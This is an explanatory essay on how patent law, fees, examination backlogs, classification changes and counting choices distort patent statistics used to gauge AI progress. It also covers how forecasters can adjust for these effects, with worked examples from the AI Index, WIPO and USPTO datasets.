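# Patent statistics as evidence of AI progress: how law, fees and filing practice distort them, and how to adjust

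## How patent statistics are produced and how AI forecasters use them

Patent statistics are counts, shares and averages that government offices and researchers calculate from patent records. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In most countries it lasts twenty years from the filing date, and in return the owner publishes a description of how the invention works. Patent offices sort these descriptions by technology and keep them permanently, which makes them one of the longest and most detailed records of invention. Economists have used them to study technical change for decades.

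Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same records in three ways. Many take a yearly rise in the number of AI patents as a sign that the field is speeding up. Some economists use patents in their models to measure either research effort or the ideas it produces. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), an economics paper on Europe's position in AI, uses patents as a proxy for technological capabilities. Some researchers use the pattern of citations between patents to predict how fast a technology will improve.

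Forecasters usually want to know about AI capability progress, meaning improvement in what AI systems can do or in what it costs to do it. Patent counts are an indirect measure of this because they also depend on companies' decisions to file, fees, legal tests, examiners' backlogs and publication dates, any of which can change while the pace of invention stays the same.

### One application from filing to citation

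A hypothetical small company in Ohio invents a way to shrink neural networks so that they run on a phone. The dates in this example are made up, but the waiting times are close to recent ones at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

In March 2021 the company files a provisional application, a cheap placeholder. According to SMU's *Demystifying the USPTO Patenting Process*, it fixes a priority date, expires after a year and never goes to an examiner. It also doesn't appear in patent statistics, because the major patent databases leave out provisional applications, as Lerner and Seru point out in *The use and misuse of patent data*.

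In March 2022, just before the year runs out, the company files the real application, with a full description and a list of claims, the numbered sentences that define what it wants to own. The application is now included in the filing count, the number of applications submitted in a period. USPTO director Squires (2026) testified in March 2026 that the office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal year 2025, up 2% from the year before. The office also assigns classification codes to the company's application, which analysts later use, together with keywords, to decide whether it is an AI application.

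On the same day the company files a counterpart in China. The American and Chinese applications belong to one patent family, the set of all applications and patents in any country that protect the same invention. A family count is the number of these families, so this invention adds one to it however many countries the company files in. Lerner and Seru put the cost of global protection for a single patent at many hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and firms choose carefully which inventions to take abroad.

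The USPTO publishes the application in September 2022, eighteen months after the earliest date that the applicant relies on, which here is the provisional's. The public therefore sees it six months after the full filing, instead of the eighteen months it would have taken without a provisional. The law requires the office to publish most applications of this type (Beliveau and Ma, 2022, *Recent Developments in AI and USPTO Open Data*). The main exception is for applicants who file only in the United States and ask for secrecy.

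This publication lag matters more for AI than for patents as a whole. The office can count its total filings within weeks, but outsiders can't tell that an application concerns AI until they can read it, so every count of AI filings is missing some of the most recent ones. Foreign offices can be even slower. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), a chart with data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ends in 2021 although the site updated it in April 2026. Counts by company have a further gap because, as Lerner and Seru explain, the USPTO does not assign a patent to its owner until shortly before the patent issues.

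Until January 2024 the application waits in the unexamined inventory, which USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* defines as the applications that have not yet had a first written response. An examiner then searches earlier patents and papers and writes that response, called an office action. It rejects the claims because they cover an abstract idea, which is not eligible for a patent under Section 101 of the patent statute, and because they are obvious in light of two earlier patents, which fails Section 103. Office actions are also a source of data, and Beliveau and Ma describe a USPTO dataset that covers 4.4 million of them from 2008 to mid-2017.

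The average wait for a first office action rose from under 14.7 months in fiscal year 2019, according to ExecutiveGov's *USPTO Reports Patent Pendency Figures for Fiscal Year 2019*, to 22.2 months in February 2026, according to Squires. The average covers only applications that received their first action in the latest three months, so it can rise when the office clears old applications. That is probably part of why it rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 while the backlog was falling.

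The company has three months to answer, or six if it pays (Santa Clara University has a short guide to these deadlines). It narrows its claims, and in July 2024 it receives a "final" rejection, which does not end the application. In October it pays for a request for continued examination, which reopens the same application and so does not add to the count of new filings. The request does affect other statistics, because the USPTO's records treat it as an intermediate abandonment. A real abandonment happens when an applicant gives up or misses a deadline.

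In March 2025 the examiner sends a notice of allowance, and the application enters the allowance rate:

$$\text{allowance rate} = \frac{\text{allowed}}{\text{allowed} + \text{abandoned}}$$

The rate depends on whether an analyst counts the applications that the office decided this month or those that applicants filed in some past month. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) computes a rate of about 75% for current decisions and explains why the rate by filing month lags. Applications from 2020 take two to four years to resolve, so their rate reflects how examiners behaved in roughly 2022 to 2024.

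Before the patent issues, in May 2025, the company files a continuation, a further application that claims more from the same description and keeps its original date. The continuation has its own serial number and adds one to the 2025 filing count, one to the unexamined inventory and, if granted, one to a later grant count, all without a new invention. Lerner and Seru warn that most databases record only the latest application date, which would make an idea from 2021 appear to be from 2025.

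The company pays the issue fee and the patent issues in June 2025, 39 months after the full filing and 51 months after the provisional. It enters the American grant count, the number of patents issued in a period, only at this point. The USPTO's average time from filing to grant was about 34 months in 2016, which Lerner and Seru call deceptively low because the measurement restarts with each continuation. The Chinese office had granted the counterpart in November 2023.

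The last statistic is forward citations, the citations that a patent receives from later patents. Many researchers read them as a sign of influence. About 60% of citations come from examiners, not from the inventors or their lawyers, according to studies that Lerner and Seru cite, and around a quarter of all patents are never cited. Citations also build up slowly, and AI patents mostly receive their first within two to three years of publication. At the end of 2026, the citation count of a patent from 2025 therefore still mostly reflects its age, a problem known as truncation.

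### The accounting identity

The steps above combine into a simple product. Patents granted equal inventions, times applications per invention, times the share that the office allows, spread over time by the office's delays. With a typical delay of D years between filing and decision, grants in year t are:

$$G_t = I_{t-D} \times a_{t-D} \times s_t \times W_t$$

Here I is the number of inventions and a is the propensity to patent, the number of applications per invention. The share allowed, s, is dated by the decision because examiners apply the rules in force when they decide. W is the office's pace, the number of months' worth of filings it finishes in a year divided by twelve. An office with a constant delay has W = 1. An office that finishes fifteen months of filings in twelve has W = 1.25, and its delay shrinks by three months over the year. Using a single D is a simplification, because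 each year's grants come from several years of filings. The exact version adds up the contributions of all of them.

Between any two years the ratios multiply, so the changes in logarithms add:

$$\Delta \ln G = \Delta \ln I + \Delta \ln a + \Delta \ln s + \Delta \ln W$$

For small changes, these are percentage growth rates. If inventions grow by 3%, applications per invention by 4% and the share allowed by 1%, grants grow by about 8%. The forecaster wants to know the growth in inventions but observes only the growth in grants.

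The invented figures in this table show how far apart the two can be.

| Term | Earlier year | Later year | Ratio | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions (I) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Applications per invention (a) | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| Share allowed (s) | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Office's pace (W) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Patents granted (G) | 750 | 1,500 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

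Grants double while the number of inventions stays the same. All three changes are plausible: companies file somewhat more continuations, examiners become more lenient about eligibility, and the office works down its queue. The queue can't shrink forever, and once the delay stops shrinking, W returns to 1 and grants fall by a fifth, to 1,200, again with no change in invention.

Grant counts can also understate growth. If inventions double to 2,000 while applications per invention drop to 1.0, the share allowed to 50% and the pace to 0.75, grants stay at 750, and a forecaster would see no growth.

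### Where the law and the office set each term

Fees, subsidies and company strategy mainly affect how many applications are filed per invention. A fee change affects the patent office's filing total immediately, but American grants only about three years later. Expectations about eligibility also affect this number, since a company that thinks its claims will fail may keep the method secret instead of filing.

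The share of applications allowed depends on the legal tests. By statute, an invention must be a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter (Section 101), new (102), not obvious (103), and described well enough for a skilled person to build it (112). Software and AI applications have trouble mostly with Section 101, because of the courts' exception for abstract ideas. When the courts or the USPTO change how they read that section, the change applies to applications already in the queue, so grants can rise or fall within months even though the filings themselves have not changed. This difference in timing lets an analyst tell a change in fees from a change in eligibility.

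Examiner workload determines how quickly applications are processed, and it has changed sharply in the past few years. USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) records growth of almost 262,000 in the unexamined inventory over four years, from 576,103 in 2020. Squires reported a peak of almost 838,000 in January 2025, a fall to 788,229 by the end of fiscal year 2025, and a target of about 688,000 a year later. If filings hold at 475,000, reaching the target requires roughly 575,000 first office actions in a year, or a W of about 1.2 at that stage of the process. USPTO (2026) announced that by April 2026 first actions were exceeding new filings for the first time in nearly a decade. Some of the applications examined will become patents over the next year or two, raising the grant count whether or not invention has increased.

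Workload probably affects the share of applications allowed as well, though it is harder to say in which direction. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report from Congress's auditors, warned that the effort to cut the backlog puts examination quality and examiner retention at risk. Faster first actions also bring more rejections for applicants to answer, and Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* partly attributes the recent surge in those requests to the shrinking backlog. Clerical delays can also push some patents from one year's count into the next. Notices of allowance were going out late until a ten-member team at USPTO cut the processing time from 25 minutes to 6 per application in 2026.

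Publication rules change which applications analysts can see without changing the number of grants. Until 2000 the USPTO kept applications confidential until they were granted. A series of American applications that spans that year therefore includes mostly successful applications before the change and both successful and failed ones after it, so part of any jump between the two periods comes from the rule.

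### The AI Index as a count of momentum

The best-known use of patent counts as a sign of momentum is in the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The chapter with the patent figures, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), has granted AI patents growing "exponentially", from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. That is an average of about 29% a year, but growth in the final year was only 8.2%. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. The chapter lists patent grants, next to publications and citations, as evidence that China leads in research. (It gives the American number as 15,290 in the text and 15,920 in a chart. Only the second fits the 12.1%, so the first is presumably a slip.)

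According to its appendix, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) identifies AI patents in PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, by keywords in titles and abstracts and by classification codes. It keeps only granted patents and counts each family once. This improves on raw counts by removing most continuations and foreign copies from a in the identity. But a still reflects the choice of whether to patent an invention at all, and the series is not adjusted for s or W.

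To count patents by country, Stanford HAI credits each family to the office that published its earliest grant. The Ohio company's invention got its Chinese patent in November 2023 and its American one in June 2025, so it would enter the AI Index as a Chinese patent. Our World in Data assigns each family to the place of first filing, so it would count the same invention as American.

China supplies three-quarters of the total, so the world series depends heavily on the law and practice of its patent office. A rise of eleven or twelve percent in Chinese grants alone, whatever its cause, would produce the whole 8.2% increase. Stanford HAI cautions in a footnote that patent laws vary between countries.

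Patent grants also lag applications by years. The newest figures in the 2026 edition are for 2024, and at American delays a patent granted that year was filed in about 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Chinese grants may come faster. Still, a forecaster who reads the slowdown to 8.2% as evidence about AI in 2024 is mostly looking at inventions from several years earlier and at how the patent offices operated in 2024.

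## Choose which AI patents to count

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, according to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster therefore has to decide how to identify AI patents, as well as what unit to count, which date to use and which offices to include. Each decision affects the growth rate as well as the total. In one set of 2026 figures on generative AI, annual growth is 64% or 31%, depending only on the unit counted.

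### How to recognise an AI patent

Analysts identify AI patents by searching their text for keywords, looking up the patent offices' classification codes, checking whether they cite AI research, or training a machine-learning model on hand-labelled examples. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared four such methods on the patents that the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019, so any difference between the results comes from the method.

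The keyword set comes from searching titles, abstracts, claims and descriptions for over forty terms. This method is simple, but the result depends on the terms chosen. Patents matching any of four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) make up most of the set, and searching for "robot" can include patents on machines that contain no AI.

The citation set contains every patent that cites at least one paper in the AI category of Web of Science, an index of academic journals. This ties each patent to research, but only about a third of the American patents granted in 2019 cite any science, and the method can't identify AI patents among the rest.

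The third set follows a method that combines keywords with classification codes, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) reprints WIPO's search terms, which range from "deep learning" to general statistical terms such as "clustering" and "regression model". WIPO counts some patents as AI only when a term and a code occur together, presumably to exclude ordinary statistics.

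USPTO researchers built the last set by training a model on the abstracts, claims and citations of known AI patents and of patents far removed from AI.

| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Average yearly growth, 1990–2019 | Average yearly growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 16% | 22% |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | 15% | 11% |
| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 14% | 18% |
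| USPTO's model | 595,047 | 13% | 12% |
| All US patents | – | 5% | 8% |

The methods together flag 735,565 different patents, but only 10,859 appear in all four sets. Hötte and colleagues report this overlap as 1.36%, although their totals imply about 1.5%. The keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded 9%. But only 16% of the keyword patents appear in all three other sets, so the set's size is not the main reason the methods disagree.

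The growth rates are close over thirty years but far apart in the last decade. At 22% a year a count doubles in about three and a half years, while at 11% it takes more than six and a half. The keyword and WIPO counts were accelerating towards 2019 while the citation and USPTO counts were slowing down, so two forecasters using different counts in 2020 could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same patents. Pairwise tests in the paper find none of these differences in growth statistically significant, but with only ten yearly values per decade, the tests had little chance of detecting them.

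Hötte and colleagues compare methods of identifying AI patents by how well each reproduces the features of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did. The keyword set does best on this test, but they don't say which method identifies AI best. Fast growth is one of the features tested, so a forecaster who picks the keyword set for this reason has assumed the growth that the count was supposed to measure. Their advice to use several methods is more useful to a forecaster. If one method shows acceleration and another doesn't, the forecaster shouldn't treat the acceleration as established.

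Keyword counts overstate growth, probably in part because vocabulary changes. Large language models are by definition autoregressive, meaning they produce each word from the words before it. Yet WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) reports that patent families about "autoregressive models" rose only from 126 in 2023 to 557 in 2025, while those about large language models rose from 881 to over 14,100. WIPO suggests that applicants now prefer the newer term. Some of the sixteenfold rise in large language model patents therefore probably comes from relabelling, so a keyword list needs a technique's older names as well as its current one.

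### The USPTO's AI patent dataset

The USPTO published its model's results in 2021 as the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, which many economists use. USPTO researchers have since rebuilt it, and *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. It covers 15.4 million American documents published from 1976 to 2023 and counts a document as AI if it belongs to any of eight components, such as machine learning, vision, speech and AI hardware. Since the dataset lists published applications and granted patents separately, a successful invention usually appears twice.

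Two figures describe the quality of such a model. Precision is the share of flagged patents that really are AI, and recall is the share of real AI patents that the model flags. On a sample of 368 documents that patent examiners had labelled, the original model had a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. This looks disastrous, but it matters less for a total than for a list of individual patents. If N is the true number of AI patents and M the number flagged, both sides of this equation count the real AI patents among those flagged:

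$$N \times \text{recall} = M \times \text{precision} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = N \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the original model the ratio is 37.5/40.5, or 0.93. The total comes out only 7% too low, because the false alarms nearly replace the patents that the model missed. Growth comes out right as long as the ratio stays constant:

$$\Delta \ln M = \Delta \ln N + \Delta \ln \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

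The ratio probably changes over time. The model gives each document a score between 0 and 1 and counts it as AI above some threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the new version flags about 50% more documents per year than the old one. Pairolero and colleagues found that the new version matches the old one's most balanced setting at a threshold of 81% for the years 2000 to 2014, but 90% from 2017 on. With any single threshold, the new version therefore shows faster growth across those years than the old one. The researchers offer 86% as a compromise and also publish the raw scores, so a forecaster can compute growth at 81%, 86% and 90% and report the range.

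The rebuilt model is better, though the evidence for this is thin. The two versions disagree on 55% of the documents that at least one of them flags as AI. Reviewers checked a small batch of these disagreements from 2019 and found that the new model was right about whether a document was AI in 19 of 30 cases, and the old one in 11. In a second review, of 300 documents that only the new model had flagged, reviewers accepted 39%. Each reviewer read a different hundred documents, and their acceptance rates ranged from 20% to 59%. Even USPTO examiners who specialise in AI had a precision of only about 35% on a random sample. Much of the error therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as AI, which a better model can't resolve.

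Fang and colleagues report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3% for their own classifier, but these scores are not comparable with the USPTO's 40.5%. They tested their classifier on held-out parts of the USPTO's training examples, where the negative cases are patents chosen for being remote from AI. The USPTO's figure comes from documents outside the training examples, where the hard cases are. The model in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025) had a similar drop in precision, from 96% on its test set to 81% on unseen data. Fang and colleagues' classifier has the advantage of applying one standard to both American and Chinese patents. It finds 876,668 AI patents among American grants from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 among Chinese grants from 2010 to 2023, and the Chinese patents it labels as AI do cite American AI patents more than other Chinese patents do.

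A narrow method of identifying AI patents gives a much lower total than a broad one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose data Our World in Data uses, relies on classification codes and keywords. Pairolero and colleagues note that it found just over 10,000 granted AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020. The USPTO's original model, at its balanced setting, flags nearly 150,000 documents for the same year in the United States alone. Joining the two series would create a jump larger than any real change.

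The USPTO's dataset also stops too early for many current questions. USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* still listed 2023 as the final year of data when the office updated the page in July 2026. Because of the eighteen-month publication lag, the data contain almost nothing filed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How reclassification breaks a series

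Patent offices often revise their classification codes, because examiners use them to search for earlier inventions. In the mid-2010s the United States replaced its own system with the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which it runs with the European Patent Office (EPO). The old system had a class for artificial intelligence, number 706. To continue a count of class 706, an analyst has to choose replacement CPC codes, and the count will probably jump or drop at the switch.

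Offices also move old patents into new classes. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, found that 40% of the patents granted in 1976 had since moved to a different main class. They liken applying current classes to old patents to looking at the past "with today's glasses". Patents from computing and electronics were among those that often moved to other fields.

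An analyst can therefore count patents by the codes printed on each document or by the codes in force today, and each choice has a drawback. A count based on printed codes jumps whenever an office creates a code. The code for combinations of neural networks, G06N 3/045, and its subcode for encoder-decoder networks, the design of the original transformer, have existed only since January 2023, according to Patent Classification Explorer's *G06N 3/045 Combinations of networks*. That was two months after ChatGPT came out. In a count based on printed codes, patents for encoder-decoder networks therefore seem to start suddenly just after its release, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for a reaction to ChatGPT.

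Counting by current codes avoids the jump, but past counts change as offices reclassify old patents, so a count for 2018 can differ between data downloaded in 2022 and in 2026. Reclassification can also take years. According to the legend in USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1407* (2023), offices freeze an outgoing code and delete it only when its documents have moved. For the pattern recognition group, G06F 18/00, the offices kept a warning about unfinished reclassification until Cooperative Patent Classification's *CPC Notice of Changes 1728* (2025) removed it. Counts of its subgroups made before January 2025 may have missed some patents.

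Patent classification codes change often. The CPC has three or four releases a year, and EPO's *CPC update* lists 85 revision projects for 2025. USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1573* (2024) added G06T 5/60, a code for improving images with machine learning, and moved several neighbouring codes. China's office adopted a new edition of the separate International Patent Classification on January 1, 2026, with 517 new codes and 206 deletions, according to Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *The latest International Patent Classification (Edition 2026.01) has been put into use* (2025). Semiconductors now have their own class, H10, which a WIPO expert committee described as a significant structural change. A count of AI chips that uses only the older codes will show a false decline.

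Software that assigns classification codes to patents also makes errors. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) found in tests that these errors were most common in categories that cut across technologies, and were large enough to affect the indicators researchers build from the codes.

A forecaster can measure a break by running the same query on two snapshots of the database. Suppose a query finds 1,000 AI patents for 2020 in a 2022 snapshot and 1,300 in a 2026 snapshot. The log difference of 0.26 comes from reclassification, since all the 2020 patents had been granted before the first snapshot. The notices of change include lists that match old codes to new ones, and adding the old codes to the query should remove most of the gap. Text-based methods only partly avoid this problem. Pairolero and colleagues used code queries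 to choose their model's training examples, and had to rewrite the queries because so many AI codes had changed.

### Units, dates and offices

Counting patent families avoids most of the duplicates in application counts. If the count includes pending applications, it also avoids the delays in grant counts. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, get similar benefits by counting only priority filings, the first application for each invention, whether or not an office later granted it. They found 42,971 AI priority filings between 1974 and 2018, over half of them from the last four years of that period. Chinese counts also need to exclude utility models, a cheaper right that the Chinese office grants without a full examination. Fang and colleagues do this by counting only "invention" patents.

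The choice of date matters because it determines the year in which an invention is counted. The Ohio company's invention from the previous section counts toward 2021 by first filing, 2022 by publication, 2023 by its Chinese grant and 2025 by its American one. The first filing is closest to the invention itself, but a series based on it is always incomplete for the latest year and a half. A series by publication date has no such gap, although its latest year describes inventions from about eighteen months before.

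Counting patents at a single office keeps the law and fees the same for every patent at any one time, which makes the corrections in later sections much easier. It also gives a very different growth figure from a worldwide count. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Presents AI Strategy as AI Patent Applications Soar by 33%* (2025) reports that AI-related applications in the United States were up 33% since 2018. WIPO's worldwide figures imply that AI patent families rose by about 90% between 2023 and 2025, from roughly 230,000 to over 435,000. The definitions and periods differ, so the choice of office explains only part of the gap. For comparisons between countries, Leusin and colleagues use the inventors' location, because the owner's location shows who holds the rights, not where the knowledge arose.

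### WIPO's generative AI figures

WIPO's 2026 update shows how much the unit matters. It counts generative AI patent families by year of earliest publication, and also counts international patent families, which are those published in at least two jurisdictions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families | about 14,000 | 18,862 | 37,808 | 64% |
| International families | 1,931 | – | 3,297 | 31% |
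| International share | 14% | – | 9% | |

The growth rates are the yearly rates that would produce the same rise over two years:

$$\sqrt{\frac{37{,}808}{14{,}000}} - 1 \approx 0.64 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{3{,}297}{1{,}931}} - 1 \approx 0.31$$

A count growing 64% a year doubles in about 17 months, compared with about 31 months at 31% a year. The 64% is an average of two very different years, as the count of all families grew by about 35% in 2024 and by 100% in 2025. Given the usual lag between filing and publication, the families published in 2025 were filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so the doubling is consistent with a rush to file after ChatGPT. But SoftBank alone accounts for nearly 3,000 of the families published in 2025.

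WIPO gives two reasons why so few families are international. The first is that Chinese applicants file mostly at home, where subsidies have also encouraged filing. Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025. The second is that many families are recent, and applicants often file in their own country first and add others later. Treaty rules allow them twelve months to file abroad under the original date, or about thirty months to choose countries if they start with an international application, so a family from 2025 may not have had time to become international.

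Domestic filing in China explains why the international share is low, but doesn't easily explain its fall from 14% to 9%. Chinese patent families grew by 64% a year, the same rate as the world total, so China's weight in the total hardly changed. American families grew by 92% a year, and Leusin and colleagues describe American applicants as the ones who seek protection for AI abroad. The faster American growth alone should have raised the international share a little. Either applicants became less inclined to file abroad, or the age of the families accounts for most of the fall.

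Age could account for the whole difference. If the 2025 families eventually reach the 14% that the 2023 families show now, about 1,900 more of them will become international, and both series will have grown by 64% a year. Growth in international families is therefore probably between 31% and 64% a year. To narrow this range, an analyst can compare families at the same age, for example by counting those that had a foreign publication within twelve months of their first publication. The last of the 2025 families will reach that age at the end of 2026.

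The main argument for counting international patent families is that protection abroad is expensive, so a company that pays for it probably expects the invention to earn money. A subsidy or a lenient examiner in one country also has less effect on the count. International families are therefore the better choice for comparing countries or filtering out filings of little value. However, the counts respond slowly and leave out good inventions whose owners only need a large home market, which affects China most. They also depend on a company's budget for foreign filing, which can change while its research stays the same.

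### Which series for which question

| Forecasting question | Recognise AI by | Count | Date by | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI patenting speeding up? | Two methods, one based on text and one on codes | Families | First publication | All, with China shown separately |
| How much AI invention do companies expect to sell abroad? | Either | International families of equal age | First publication | All |
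| How do the United States and China compare? | One classifier for both | Invention patents, with international families alongside | First filing | Both |
| Did a new fee change behaviour? | Codes from one snapshot | Applications | Filing | The office that changed the fee |
| Did a new eligibility rule change outcomes? | Codes from one snapshot | Allowances and grants | Decision | The office that changed the rule |
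| How fast is one technique spreading? | Keywords, including older names | Families | First filing | All |

At the end of 2026, any of these series based on published applications is nearly complete only for inventions first filed by about mid-2025.

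## Check what a patent series says about AI capability

Even a carefully defined patent series may not track AI capability closely. Some research assumes that it does. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), for example, measures improvement in AI by how fast several groups of AI patents grew from 1990 to 2020. Its justification is that image and text recognition got much better while patents mentioning machine learning multiplied. But many things grew in those years, so this is weak evidence. A stronger test is to check whether, among technologies whose performance engineers have measured for decades, those with more patents improved faster.

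### What predicts how fast a technology improves

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, ran this test on 28 technologies, including batteries, wind turbines and computer chips. They described each one's performance q, such as watts per dollar, with an exponential curve:

$$q(t) = q_0\, e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

The exponent k is the improvement rate. For integrated circuits, k is about 0.36, so the number of transistors on a chip grows by a factor of $e^{0.36} \approx 1.4$ each year and doubles in just under two years, which is Moore's law. The researchers then collected the US patents on each technology from 1976 to mid-2013 and calculated ten statistics from them.

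The number of patents was only weakly correlated with k. The correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between technologies and is not statistically significant (p = 0.085). With only 28 technologies, a moderate link is still possible, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.63. Patent counts can be misleading. For example, wind power has more patents than magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), 2,493 compared with 1,769, but it improved about 10% a year while MRI improved about 60%.

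Citations did much better. The average number of citations that a technology's patents received within three years had a correlation of 0.76 with k. The best model added the patents' average publication year and explained 64% of the variation. Its coefficients need care, because the original article rounded them so heavily that an average technology gets a k of about 9 instead of 0.23. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, give usable ones:

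$$k = -31.197 + 0.0155 \times \text{average year} + 0.141 \times \text{early citations per patent}$$

A forecaster shouldn't apply this formula to AI, because AI patents are nearly all recent and the formula gives recent patents a high k. A field with an ordinary 2.96 early citations per patent and an average publication year of 2022 gets a k of 0.56, close to the fastest rate measured in the 28 technologies. Most of that 0.56 comes from the publication year.

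Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, replaced the citation count with a measure of centrality and extended the test to 30 technologies. Citations link patents into chains, from old inventions to new ones. A patent's centrality is the number of chains that pass through it, so a patent with three chains leading in and four leading out has a centrality of twelve. Fields and periods differ in how much they cite, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled networks, in which every patent kept its number of citations and their ages. They then ranked each patent's result against those of patents granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

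This centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates (strictly, in their logarithms). The researchers also repeatedly trained the model on 15 of the technologies and tested it on the other 15, and centrality was the most reliable predictor. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use this version of the equation:

$$k = e^{6.217X - 4.974} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

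X is the average centrality of the field's patents three years after grant. The second factor corrects for fitting the model to logarithms, and is about 1.2 for the technologies in the training data. A field of average centrality, with X = 0.5, has a predicted k of about 0.19. Each increase of 0.11 in X doubles the predicted rate, so small errors in X change the prediction a lot.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists observed and predicted improvement rates. Of the 30 predictions, 21 are within a factor of two of the observed rate, even though the model was trained on these same technologies. That accuracy is enough to tell a fast field from a slow one, but not enough for a forecast that depends on whether AI improves twofold or fourfold a year.

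Patent text also contains some information about improvement rates. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) counted six words, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in each field's 100 most-cited patents. These words signal that changing one part of a design causes trouble in another. Fields with fewer of them tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 across 27 technologies. The content of patents and the links between them therefore seem to be better evidence than the number of patents.

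### Software rates and the limits of the method

Singh and colleagues applied the equation to 1,757 fields that cover 97% of American patents. Most fields improve slowly, with a k below 0.25 in over 80% of them. The 20 fastest all involve software, and the fastest is the management of client-server networks, at 228.8% a year. This figure is k times 100, so taken literally it means almost a tenfold improvement every year. It's hard to name any measure on which such software improved that quickly for decades.

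The software predictions extrapolate beyond the training data, in which no technology had a k above 0.65 or a centrality above 0.76. A k of 2.288 requires a centrality of about 0.90. For electronic computation, the training technology closest to software, the model predicts a k of 1.02, but the observed rate is 0.33. The top-ranked field also changed between versions of the study. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the published version ranks a different software field first, at 216%.

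The number of patents explains only about 2% of the variation in these predicted rates. This is weaker evidence against patent counts than Benson and Magee's test, because the rates are also derived from patents and the shuffling already removes much of the effect of a field's size. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier measurements in which performance kept improving exponentially although the number of patents did not. A slowdown in patenting, such as the one in the AI Index's 2024 figures, is therefore compatible with steady progress in AI.

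The method also assumes that each field has one constant k, so it can't detect the accelerations that AI forecasters often look for. It depends on two patent classification systems, because it identifies the patents on a technology by taking those that belong to both a certain class in the old American system and a certain class in the international one. The USPTO ran the two systems in parallel only until mid-2015, and the data of Singh and colleagues end that June. Researchers can't define fields this way from later patents, which include most of those on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

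### Predicted and measured rates for AI

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, worked around the second limit. They used keywords and current classification codes to identify 19,978 American AI patents granted up to September 2020, sorted them into subfields, and applied the centrality equation. They selected these patents differently from the ones in the training data, which adds an error of unknown size to their predictions.

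They found that AI as a whole would rank second among the 30 measured technologies, which puts its k between about 0.50 and 0.65. Text generation had the highest k of any AI subfield, at 1.96. Robotics had 0.59, computer vision 0.47, and brain-computer interfaces were near the bottom at 0.1. The researchers could not check these figures against measured performance because, in their view, AI had no agreed overall measure of performance.

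There are now several measurements for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models instead of training them. It uses the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to actual costs. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares this figure with a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's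 chief executive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. By this estimate, the computation that later developers need to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year by a weighted average across capability levels and 16-fold by the median.

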